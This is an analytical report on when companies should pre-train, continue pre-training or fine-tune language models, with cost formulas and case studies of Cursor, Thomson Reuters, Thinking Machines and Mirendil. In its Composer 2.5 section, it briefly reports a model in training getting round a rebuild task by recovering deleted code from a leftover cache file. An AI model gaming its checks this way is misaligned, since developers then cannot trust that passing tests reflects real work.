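Pre-training a new model with specialist text in the mix costs the most. The most direct evidence for doing so comes from *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a company should save its specialist data for fine-tuning or also include it in pre-training. The study comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the result.

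They used three datasets of about 300 million tokens each: music, mostly tunes in a text notation, chemistry, and mathematical proofs. For each subject, they pre-trained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The specialist share was 0.1, 1, 2 or 5 per cent, and the rest was Dolma, a general corpus. The models saw the specialist text many times:

passes = pre-training tokens × specialist share / tokens in the dataset

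At 5 per cent, this is 200 billion × 0.05 / 300 million, or about 33 passes. The researchers pre-trained the baseline model only on Dolma. They then fine-tuned every model on the specialist dataset, tuning the learning rate for each, and kept each model's version with the lowest loss on held-out specialist text. They also pre-trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of Dolma and fine-tuned it in the same way.

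| Specialist data | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pre-training tokens | Share of the gap to the 3-billion model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The savings column shows how many fewer tokens the specialised model needed to match the baseline's best result. The reductions in loss are small, but some led to useful gains in accuracy. With a 2 per cent specialist share, scores on multiple-choice tests rose by up to 6 points in mathematics and 4 points in music theory.

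The smaller specialised model beat the larger fine-tuned one only on mathematical proofs. A DatologyAI blog post (2026) with the same title wrongly says that the smaller model won "by 33%". The specialised model's improvement was 33 per cent larger than the gap between the two general models, and that gap may have been small.

Early mixing seems to work mainly by reducing overfitting. In fine-tuning, the loss on held-out text began to rise after about five passes over the specialist data. In pre-training, the models tolerated 33 passes because most of each batch was general text. Models that had seen specialist data in pre-training also needed less adjustment during fine-tuning, so they forgot less general knowledge. Replaying general text during fine-tuning did not close the gap with early mixing, but the researchers tried this only on music, with replay shares of 10 and 20 per cent.

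Kotha and Liang of Stanford University provide some independent support. Moving part of the target text into the main stage of pre-training improved their small models at mathematics and instruction following beyond what replay achieved, but did not help with code.

### When the advantage disappears

Early mixing helps less when general pre-training already covers the subject. Baek and colleagues tested this with small models that learned to translate English into Japanese. Mixing in the translation data early reduced the final loss by about 5 per cent when Japanese made up 0.1 per cent of the ordinary pre-training text, and by about 2 per cent when it made up 10 per cent.

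A company would find it hard to predict the benefit from its documents alone. Five standard measures of the difference between two bodies of text gave conflicting rankings of music, chemistry and proofs. Only a general model's loss after fine-tuning ranked them correctly, so the cheapest useful test is to fine-tune a general model first and measure its loss.

The advantage can also disappear when the dataset is small and the training run is long. When the music experiment was repeated with only 3 million and 30 million tokens of specialist data, early mixing helped in runs of 40 billion tokens, but from 120 billion it helped less and sometimes hurt. With 3 million tokens, even a 0.1 per cent share of a 200-billion-token run means about 67 passes over the specialist data.

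The 30-million-token dataset worked better when it was added only in the last 20 billion tokens of pre-training, at 1 per cent of the mix, after 180 billion tokens of general text. A company with a small archive could do this from another developer's intermediate checkpoint, without paying for most of the run. With only 3 million specialist tokens, the model overfitted even when they were added late.

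The best share also falls as the run gets longer. To predict it, Baek and colleagues split the loss on held-out specialist text into two parts:

test loss = training loss + gap between test and training loss

The training loss falls as a power of the number of pre-training tokens, while the gap grows as another power, and the specialist share affects both. Fitted to runs with shares of up to 5 per cent, the formula correctly predicted that a 10 per cent share would start to overfit at about 70 billion tokens. It also predicted that a 2 per cent share would overtake a 5 per cent share at about 280 billion tokens, which roughly matched longer runs. A few small trial runs can therefore help a developer choose a share before paying for a long run.

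The study shows that early mixing improves a pre-training run that someone has already decided to pay for. It does not show whether the resulting 1-billion-parameter model would beat a free model of the same size that the company had fine-tuned on the same data, which is the most important comparison for a company. The general models in the study had seen only 200 billion tokens, while many free, downloadable models have seen trillions.

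### The break-even point

Baek and colleagues argue that fine-tuning looks cheap only because companies ignore the cost of running the model afterwards. Generating or reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model saves a little on every token it serves. Suppose a specialised model with Ns parameters, trained on Ds tokens, works as well as a free base model with Nb parameters. Pre-training the smaller one pays for itself once the number of tokens served exceeds:

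break-even tokens = 6 × Ns × Ds / (2 × (Nb − Ns))

The break-even point is the compute for pre-training divided by the compute saved on each token. For models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, this is 1.2 × 10²¹ / (4 × 10⁹), or 300 billion tokens. A service that handles a million requests a day, with 1,000 tokens each, would reach that in 300 days. Baek and colleagues put the break-even point at about 1 trillion tokens but do not show their calculation.

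The formula leaves out most of what a company would spend. At $2 an hour per chip, pre-training the small model costs only about $2,000 to $4,500, so the compute saved on 300 billion tokens is worth about the same. If salaries and failed runs added $300,000, the break-even point would rise about a hundredfold, to some 30 trillion tokens, which the same service would take about 80 years to reach.

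That estimate assumes that chips are as efficient when serving a model as when training it. They are often less efficient when generating text, which would make the saving per token larger and the wait shorter. But many large models, such as Kimi K2.5, use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, Nb should include only the active parameters, which makes the saving smaller.

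Training on more data also raises the break-even point. When the free model is three times as large as the small one, the formula simplifies to 1.5 × Ds. A small model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, which might compete with current downloadable models, would therefore have to serve 15 trillion tokens just to recover its training compute.

Free models also improve every year. If a new free 1-billion-parameter model matches the specialised one before the break-even point, the company could have saved as much without paying for pre-training. Pre-training is therefore worth the cost mainly for companies that serve a very large number of tokens in a subject that developers of general models are unlikely to cover.

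### BloombergGPT and later specialist models

BloombergGPT is the best-known cautionary example of free models catching up with a specialist one. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained this 50-billion-parameter model on about 700 billion tokens. According to Baek and colleagues, 363 billion of those came from Bloomberg's own collection of financial text, a far larger specialist share than the 1 to 5 per cent in their experiments. Bloomberg argued that one model with a good knowledge of finance would do better than a set of models fine-tuned for separate tasks.

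In the usual account, general-purpose models soon matched BloombergGPT on financial tasks. Those models also benefited from more compute and better methods, so the financial text may still have been useful. But their catching up suggests that an advantage from specialist data can be short-lived when a company also has to pay for the general part of the training.

Many later specialist models started from a general one. Yang and colleagues list examples in law, medicine, mathematics and code, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Developers made each one by continuing to pre-train an existing model, on about 15 to 620 billion tokens. The list covers only models made this way, so it cannot show how common the approach is or whether it works better than pre-training from scratch. ShopX and Composer 2 are more recent examples.

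Unlike Bloomberg's approach, this one lets the developer apply the same data and recipe to a better base model when one appears, and pay again only for the specialist training. A newer general model may still outperform the specialist model, but the developer has less money at risk.

### Paying for an unfinished model

Companies can now also pay to start from an unfinished model. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced in December 2025 that such a service was generally available (*Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025). Customers can start from pre-training, mid-training or post-training checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models and mix their own data with data selected by Amazon. The service cost $100,000 a year, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

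Amazon argues that companies that continue training open-weight models without the original data risk damaging basic skills such as following instructions. The research on forgetting partly supports this, because the adaptive replay method had a smaller advantage on benchmark tasks when Thede and colleagues had to use substitute data. But the substitute data still prevented much of the damage, and companies that start from a fully open model such as Olmo have the original data.

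Nova Forge therefore best suits a company that wants to build on Nova in particular and has enough text to benefit from adding it early. It is less useful to a company that wants its own base model for independence, because that company would still rely on Amazon for the model and much of the training data. Before paying, a customer could train a fully open model's early and final checkpoints on the same specialist data to see whether starting early helps enough to justify the fee.

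## What four companies chose and what they reported

Cursor, Thomson Reuters, Thinking Machines and Mirendil all released models of their own in 2026, from quite different starting points.

| Model | Release | Starting point | Stated scale or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 (Cursor) | March | Kimi K2.5 | Cursor did about 75% of the training, by compute |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | May | Kimi K2.5 | Cursor did about 85% |
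| Grok 4.5 (Cursor and SpaceXAI) | July | Probably a new model | 1.5 trillion parameters |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | July | A new model | 975 billion parameters, 45 trillion tokens |
| Thomson (Thomson Reuters) | August | A Qwen model | $40 million |
| Mirendil-Base (Mirendil) | October | A new model | One researcher, 3.5 months, under $10 million of compute |

Cursor's case is the most informative because the company first built on another developer's base model and then helped train a new one, and an outside firm tested the results.

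### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base

Cursor was slow to say what its models were built on. When it announced the first Composer in October 2025, it did not say whether it had started from an open-weight model (Willison, 2025). When asked directly, a Cursor researcher replied only that the company's main focus was reinforcement learning.

The announcement of Composer 2 also did not name the base model. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the base model became known after staff at Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, examined Composer 2. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to do better with the next model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models.

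The Decoder speculates that Cursor kept quiet to avoid admitting that it could not build a frontier model alone. Ordinary users could not tell that Composer 2 was built on another company's base model, so a count of companies that pre-train may be too high if it relies on their announcements.

A Cursor employee, Lee Robinson, put the base model's share at about a quarter. The Decoder reports this as a quarter of the "pretraining", but the rest includes fine-tuning, so it makes more sense as a share of all the training compute. The share implies how much Cursor spent relative to Moonshot:

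Cursor's compute / base model's compute = Cursor's share / (1 − Cursor's share) = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as the base model had needed. It avoided pre-training a model itself, but its training went far beyond light fine-tuning.

The improvement over Kimi K2.5 varied by test. Cursor ran Kimi K2.5 in its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and also listed the scores Moonshot had reported.

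| Test | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's score | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | – | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8 | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 65.1 | 73.7 |

The gain is 25 points on Cursor's own benchmark, but less than one point on SWE-bench Multilingual if Moonshot's score is the starting point.

Cursor has good reasons to prefer its own test. The typical CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code and has a 390-character description. Typical tasks in two versions of SWE-bench change 7 to 10 lines and have descriptions several times as long. Public tests also leak into training data, and OpenAI stopped reporting one of them after finding that models could reproduce the solutions from memory. But Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same harness that it used for the test, and Kimi K2.5 had never been trained in that harness. Cursor's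 customers get the full benefit of that training, but the 25 points probably overstate the gain in general programming ability.

### A better model on the same base

Cursor named the base of its next model from the start. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2 and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor needed harder tasks because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems.

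One method was to take a working codebase, have an AI agent delete a feature, and ask the model to rebuild it. The codebase's existing tests scored the attempt. Sometimes the model found a way round the task. In one case it discovered a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code from it.

Cursor also corrected single mistakes in long attempts. For example, if the model tried to use a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and recorded how the model's token probabilities changed. It then trained the model to produce the changed probabilities without the reminder. This is on-policy distillation with the model as its own teacher. It is close to pure elicitation, because the model already behaves better with the reminder.

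Artificial Analysis' *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026) gives an independent measure of the improvement. Composer 2.5 scored 62 on the firm's Coding Agent Index, an average of three tests, up from 48 for Composer 2. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (66) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (65) scored higher, both at high-effort settings. Nearly all of the gain came from one test of difficult software tasks, where the score rose from 12 to 47 per cent. Scores on the other two tests rose by two and three points.

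This is strong evidence that a company can improve a model a great deal without changing its base, though it took a lot of compute. Artificial Analysis reports Cursor's own share of the compute as about 85 per cent, so Cursor's compute rose from about three times that of the base model to almost six times (0.85 / 0.15 = 5.7). Composer 2.5 had both continued pre-training and reinforcement learning, and Cursor has not published how much each contributed.

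The models' ranking changed when the tests in the index changed. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on the May index when all three ran in Cursor's command-line software. Artificial Analysis later replaced the test on which Composer had gained most with DeepSWE. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor CLI vs. Grok Build* gives the newer scores, again with every model running in Cursor's software.

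| Model | Index | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench v2 | SWE-Atlas-QnA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 27 | 0% | 65% | 18% |
| Composer 2.5 | 38 | 16% | 67% | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 (medium effort) | 45 | 32% | 71% | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | 46 | 37% | 73% | 28% |

Composer 2.5 is still 11 points ahead of Composer 2, so the improvement on the same base was real. But it now trails both rivals, mostly because of DeepSWE. Its extra training may have carried over less well to unfamiliar tasks than its rivals' training did. A change in one test is only weak evidence of this.

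### The model trained with SpaceXAI

When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* later gave the figure as ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models.

The two companies released Grok 4.5 in July. Cursor did not explicitly say that this was the model it had announced, but the timing, joint development and size match. Musk gave the size as 1.5 trillion parameters, three times that of the previous Grok.

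Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which record how developers and AI agents work on code together. No rival has this data, which makes it the kind that the argument for pre-training depends on. Cursor also made the training mixture broader than Composer's by including research papers, science problems and other professional work.

The data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase. This gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on CursorBench, so Cursor left that score out of its announcement. Developers who choose their training data may still not know everything in it, as the developers of historical models also found.

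Grok 4.5 did well in independent tests. In Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026), it scored 76 on the coding index of the time, level with GPT-5.5 at a high-effort setting. On a later version of the index, it scored 64 and Composer 2.5 scored 38. It also answered 52 per cent of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, up from 35 per cent for Grok 4.3. But its hallucination rate, which is how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it did not answer correctly, rose from 25 to 54 per cent. Artificial Analysis notes that larger models commonly recall more facts and also answer more confidently.

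None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the new pre-training. Between Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5, the developers changed the base model, its size, the data mixture, the reinforcement learning tasks and the total compute. Artificial Analysis also tested Grok 4.5 in SpaceXAI's coding software, Grok Build, instead of Cursor's.

The extra compute alone could plausibly explain the 26-point difference. If the base model's shares of compute are right, Composer 2 used about 4 times the base model's compute in total and Composer 2.5 about 6.7 times. That increase of roughly two-thirds came with an 11-point gain on the same index. Grok 4.5, if it is the announced model, had at least ten times as much compute as Composer 2.5. Scores do not rise that regularly with compute, and Cursor's methods also improved between the two Composers, so this comparison suggests only that the 26-point difference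 is not surprisingly large.

The results for later versions of Grok also don't separate the effects of pre-training and post-training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes a model built on Grok 4.5. It had a longer "supplemental training run" on selected data before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Grok 4.5 wrote new versions of the fine-tuning examples. In September, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced a new, larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run on harder tasks. With both changes made at once, the score on CursorBench 4.0 rose from 40.4 to 46.3 per cent, and the score on a test of multi-hour terminal work rose from 20.3 to 38.0 per cent.

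To find out what the new base contributed, Cursor would have to give Kimi K2.5 and the new base the same later training, with equal total compute. It would also need a version of the new base trained without the Cursor data, because the architecture and the general text changed too.

Moonshot's progress gives a rough idea of what Cursor might have had if it had waited for a better outside base. In Artificial Analysis' *Grok Build vs. Kimi Code CLI*, Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 scored 61 on the index where Grok 4.5 scored 64. On a newer Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 49 and Grok 4.7 scored 42. Grok led on two of the three tests but scored only 32 per cent on terminal work, compared with Kimi's 67. The Kimi scores are for finished models and so include Moonshot's post-training. If Cursor could have obtained Kimi K3 on acceptable terms, it would have started only about three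 points behind Grok 4.5, before adding any training of its own.

### Thomson Reuters, Thinking Machines and Mirendil

Thomson Reuters chose continued pre-training, although it owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, whose archives might justify pre-training from scratch. It built its model, Thomson, by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models further on legal, tax and news content. It chose this method after simpler fine-tuning had damaged the model's other skills.

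That reason is about ability, and it is consistent with the research on forgetting and replay. It supports doing more than fine-tuning, but not training a new model from scratch, because the general skills Thomson Reuters wanted to protect came from Qwen.

The stated cost of $40 million is surprisingly high for this approach. At the rental price and chip speeds used in the earlier cost comparison, it would be enough to pre-train the 10-billion-parameter example model on 10 trillion tokens about 18 to 40 times. Either Thomson Reuters trained on a very large scale, or much of the money went to staff, data preparation and experiments. A company that budgets only for chips could badly underestimate the cost of such a project.

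Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, took the opposite course and pre-trained its own model, Inkling, with 975 billion parameters on 45 trillion tokens. It offers Inkling as a base for others to customise. The base model is the company's product, which is reason enough to pre-train one. Its business also depends on most customers being content to customise a model they did not pre-train.

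Inkling learned partly from other developers' models. Open models, including Kimi K2.5, which Cursor used as a base, generated the data for the early part of Inkling's post-training. Goel and colleagues' experiments with labels from small models suggest that some knowledge can pass from one model to another in this way. Later post-training may have weakened the effect, but a company that chooses Inkling because it wants a model unlike the others should test how different it is.

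Producing Mirendil-Base, a new base model, reportedly took only one researcher, three and a half months and less than $10 million of compute. On the same assumptions as before, $10 million buys roughly 3 to 6 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a model with 45 to 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens.

At this price, a company could afford its own base model without a large laboratory's budget, which makes the control claim more practical. But the low price does not show that the model can compete with free ones, so it does not strengthen the ability claim.

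Retrieval is cheaper than any of these projects, but in an internal coding test at the business software company C3 AI, retrieval alone achieved a pass rate of only 11 per cent. One internal test cannot show how other companies would fare, but the result fits the earlier finding that search helps much less with difficult problems than with looking up facts.

### Lower running costs

Cursor's clearest success is in price. At its launch, Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The Decoder lists $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, and $2.50 and $15 for GPT-5.4 with shorter inputs. On an updated CursorBench, Cursor reported the following scores and average costs per task:

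| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high effort) | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Opus 4.7 (maximum effort) | 64.8% | $11.02 |

Artificial Analysis found an even larger gap, with Composer 2.5 at $0.07 per task in May and $0.08 later. The later figure looks too low, because the firm also recorded 3.6 million tokens per task. Even if all of them were cached input, the cheapest kind, they would cost $0.72 at the price *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives. Either the token count or the cost must be wrong. Cursor's own comparison, in which Composer 2.5 costs an eighth to a twentieth as much as its closest rivals, is probably more reliable, even though Cursor sells the model.

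These are also prices, which may be well above or below what it costs a company to run its model.

Cursor attributes the savings partly to specialisation. Sanger told Bloomberg that training only on code had made a smaller, cheaper model possible. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano and a Fireworks engineer argue that a model's parameters have finite capacity, and that a specialised model can use it for one job.

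However, Composer 2 is the same size as Kimi K2.5, so specialising did not make the model smaller, and its low cost per token comes largely from Moonshot's design. "Only on code" applies at most to Cursor's part of the training, since Kimi K2.5 is a general model. A more defensible argument is that specialised training let a model of this size compete with larger ones. Cursor thinks Composer 2 is probably smaller than proprietary models of comparable ability, but the developers of those models do not disclose how big they are.

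Cursor did reduce the amount of work the model does on each task. During reinforcement learning it subtracted a penalty from the score:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k × (1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns that the model used, and k and q control how quickly the penalty levels off. For example, with k at 1 and q at 0.5, the penalty is 2 when x is 3 and 18 when x is 99, so 33 times as much work brings only nine times the penalty. The same extra effort therefore adds more to the penalty on an easy task, where a few steps should be enough, than on a hard one that needs hundreds. Among other things, the model learned to make several tool calls at once.

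A company can train this kind of efficiency into a downloaded model, so Composer's low price is an argument for post-training. Grok 4.5 costs more than Composer 2.5, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and Cursor kept both on sale. Grok 4.5 is still cheap for its ability. At launch, Artificial Analysis measured its cost at about $2.50 per coding task, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding software.

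### Independence from suppliers

Cursor had a commercial reason for having its own model, since it bought models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with them for customers. Both can sell coding subscriptions at prices Cursor would struggle to match while paying full price for their models. Cursor reportedly estimated that a $200-a-month subscription to Anthropic's Claude Code could use about $5,000 of compute. Cursor's own consumer subscriptions were losing money, according to The Decoder.

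Composer 2 partly solved this problem without a new base model, by giving Cursor a product whose price its rivals did not set. But Cursor still depended on Moonshot for the base and on Fireworks for the licence, and it would have needed Moonshot or another outside developer for each better base, a dependence that training from scratch removes.

Cursor became independent of Moonshot by joining a much larger company. In April, SpaceX obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their work together. It chose to buy Cursor, and *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) describes the deal as all-stock. When the purchase was completed in August, Cursor (2026) said the main benefit was access to SpaceX's chips, which would let it build stronger models that were also cheaper to run.

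Cursor's switch to a new base therefore came when it gained access to far more compute, including a data centre with the equivalent of a million H100 chips. The switch is a poor precedent for an independent company with the same data and a much smaller budget. Such a company is in the position Cursor was in before April, when it chose to build on Kimi K2.5.

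## Competition between developers of general-purpose models

Cursor stopped relying on Moonshot's base model only when it gained a partner with far more chips. Whether other companies also need to stop relying on another developer's base model depends on how much of a model's advantage comes from its pre-training data.

| If distinctive abilities... | Who has the advantage | Prospects for a company that builds on a shared base |
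|---|---|---|
| come only from pre-training data | Owners of rare data who can also afford to pre-train | It cannot overtake the base's maker on those abilities |
| can come later, at a higher cost | Companies with rare data or a lot of compute | It can lead in its own field for a while |
| come mostly from post-training | Companies with the best tasks, feedback and customers | It can overtake the maker wherever it trains harder |

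The second row fits the evidence best. Models that had missed a subject in pre-training caught up after further training, but not after a small amount of fine-tuning.

Cursor's Composer 2 beat Kimi K2.5, the Moonshot model it was built on, by a wide margin on Cursor's own test, but Moonshot's later Kimi K3 finished well ahead of Composer 2.5 on an independent index. A company that post-trains another developer's model can therefore overtake that developer on the work it trains for, but it may lose the lead when that developer releases its next model.

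The company can regain the lead by applying its data and methods to the new base model, as long as the maker releases it on acceptable terms. While such releases continue, the company has an advantage over its supplier because it gets all the maker's pre-training for free, and the maker never sees the company's private data. A maker that loses customers this way has good reason to tighten its licence or stop releasing models.

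### The dispute over who should pre-train

In June 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis argued on social media that pre-training no longer makes sense for anyone except frontier laboratories. According to gentic.news' *SemiAnalysis*, an AI-written summary that quotes the thread, the firm blamed "Pretrainitis", in which staff at large companies and start-ups push for pre-training runs to show impact and win promotion. The firm suggested most of them would get a better return by working on prompts with a frontier laboratory.

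Several companies were moving toward pre-training new models instead. Thinking Machines and Mirendil both released such models in the following months, and Cursor was already training one with SpaceXAI.

The break-even formula for small specialist models supports SemiAnalysis in most cases, because few companies serve enough tokens to recover the cost of pre-training. The quoted part of the thread contains no calculation, though, and a project can be profitable even if the motive for it is bad. SemiAnalysis's advice to prompt a frontier model instead is weaker. It leaves out the option of further training an open-weight model, as Cursor did with Composer. It also suits a company badly if the laboratory that makes the frontier model competes for the same customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with Cursor.

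Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* gives reasons to expect more companies to pre-train models. More developers can still build competitive models than many people expected, and those that gave up, such as Databricks and 01.ai, look like exceptions. Nvidia is reportedly spending $26 billion on open models. It publishes the training code for its Nemotron models and as much of the data as it legally can, so that other companies can modify the training process and run it themselves. Nvidia has a commercial reason to do this, since every company that trains or runs its own model needs chips.

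Nvidia's free recipe does not yet produce a competitive coding model. In a comparison Amazon published in December 2026, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 3.7 per cent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a programming test, while the best open-weight model solved 77.9 per cent. Post-training may explain much of this gap, so the gap does not show that Nvidia's pre-training data is poor.

Interconnects considers it most likely that open models will serve many specialised uses, such as repetitive tasks on a company's private data, while closed models dominate the most valuable markets. It also expects interest in complete training recipes to fall, because most people who customise models now start from a model that already reasons and uses tools.

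SemiAnalysis's advice is probably right for a typical company, but it would be a problem if every company followed it, because companies that post-train open models need someone outside the closed laboratories to keep pre-training and releasing them. Some large companies have reasons to do this even if the models earn nothing directly. Amazon sells the computing power that models run on, and Interconnects argues that a strong free model from Meta would slow the growth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue. Those reasons could change, and companies that build on the models would have no control over that.

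### Dependence on Chinese open-weight models

Many of the best open-weight models come from China, which gives American companies a particular reason to worry about supply. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a report on the subject (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It followed a seven-month investigation that used documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere.

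The committees found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures for Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models on US servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid the models' developers.

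The chairs compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after warnings in 2012 and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded, and running it on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will reach China. The chairs also have security concerns that apply even to downloaded copies, including behaviour that ordinary tests may miss.

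The main commercial risk is losing access to future models. Some new licences require certain big businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the developer, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models. A company that lost access could keep its old model but would gradually fall behind. Switching to another model also takes work. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system.

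This supply motive is easy to confuse with the ability motive because either can lead a company to pre-train. If a company would no longer want its own base model once a trusted supplier offered an equally good one on permanent terms, its concern is supply. Nothing in Airbnb's or DoorDash's account suggests that a downloaded model lacked an ability they needed. Their experience is evidence against the claim that a company needs its own pre-training data, at least for customer service.

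A company whose only motive is supply can switch to another base model, which costs far less than pre-training. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, after customers asked for an open-weight model from an American provider, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Mistral, a developer in Paris, had released the weights of Large 4 in late October. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo and Large 4 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's latest open-weight model.

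| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks from Amazon's own businesses | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 30.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business processes) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 57.8 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 89.0 | 86.2 | 86.7 |

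Ergo leads only on Amazon's own tasks. Amazon kept those tasks out of the training data, but they come from the kind of work it built the model for, so the public tests are a better guide for other companies. On three of these, Ergo scores about three or four points below the Chinese model, but on command-line work it scores 17 points below. Paul (2026), in *Amazon launches Ergo*, reports that Ergo had the best open-weight score on GDPval-AA, but five open-weight models score higher in Amazon's own table. These scores are for finished models, so they do not show which would respond best to further training.

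Ergo's licence lets companies modify the model and sell products built on it without paying Amazon, as long as they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy. But Amazon designed the model to run on its own chips, and TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), found it unclear how easily companies could run it elsewhere at first. A company that moves from Kimi to Ergo may therefore come to depend on Amazon, though less than it depended on Kimi.

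The supply of open-weight models could also tighten without government intervention. Interconnects notes that fewer open-weight developers now release their base models, and that some are trying licences that give them a share of customers' revenue. A company that builds on these models can protect itself by keeping its training data, tests and methods compatible with several base models. If a supplier withdraws, the company then loses some time but keeps most of its work.

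### Data as a barrier

If pre-training data determined what a model can do, developers with privileged access to data would be hard to compete with. Early developers collected most of their text when few websites objected. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues checked 14,000 web domains that supply training corpora and found that, in a single year, websites had put at least 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used web corpus, off limits to AI crawlers. The figure was at least 28 per cent for the most actively maintained sources in C4. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites.

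A newcomer that respects these restrictions can use a smaller amount of recent text than its older rivals could. The effect on general ability is less clear, because archives of older web pages still exist and Kandpal and colleagues found that separately assembled corpora covered nearly the same facts. The loss is probably greatest for news, discussion forums and other sources valued for being up to date.

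Developers can pay for access instead. Reddit disclosed in early 2024 that it had signed data licences totalling $203 million, with terms of two to three years. Google was reportedly paying it about $60 million a year. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. A single licence can therefore cost many times as much as a modest pre-training run, since chip rental for the 10-billion-parameter example model came to $1.0–2.2 million.

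The best-known data licensing agreements are not exclusive, so they do not shut rivals out altogether. Reddit, for example, licensed its data to both Google and OpenAI. Such deals give rich developers more of an advantage over poor ones than over each other.

Copyright rulings have a similar effect. In June 2025, US judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought and scanned, but not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. A newcomer that bought the same number of books at $20 each would pay $10 million before scanning costs, which is a serious expense for a start-up but much less than the settlement.

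The law may protect specialist databases better. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross Intelligence, a legal start-up, had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using summaries from Westlaw to build a competing search tool. Ross appealed. Its tool was not a generative model, so the case may not settle how the law treats generative models. But if courts follow the same reasoning, the owner of a specialist archive could stop a direct competitor from training on it.

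A company that starts from an open-weight model avoids much of the expense of pre-training, because the original developer has already collected the text and trained on it. The difficulty of obtaining data therefore matters most to companies that pre-train their own models. It affects other companies indirectly, by limiting how many developers can afford to keep releasing models.

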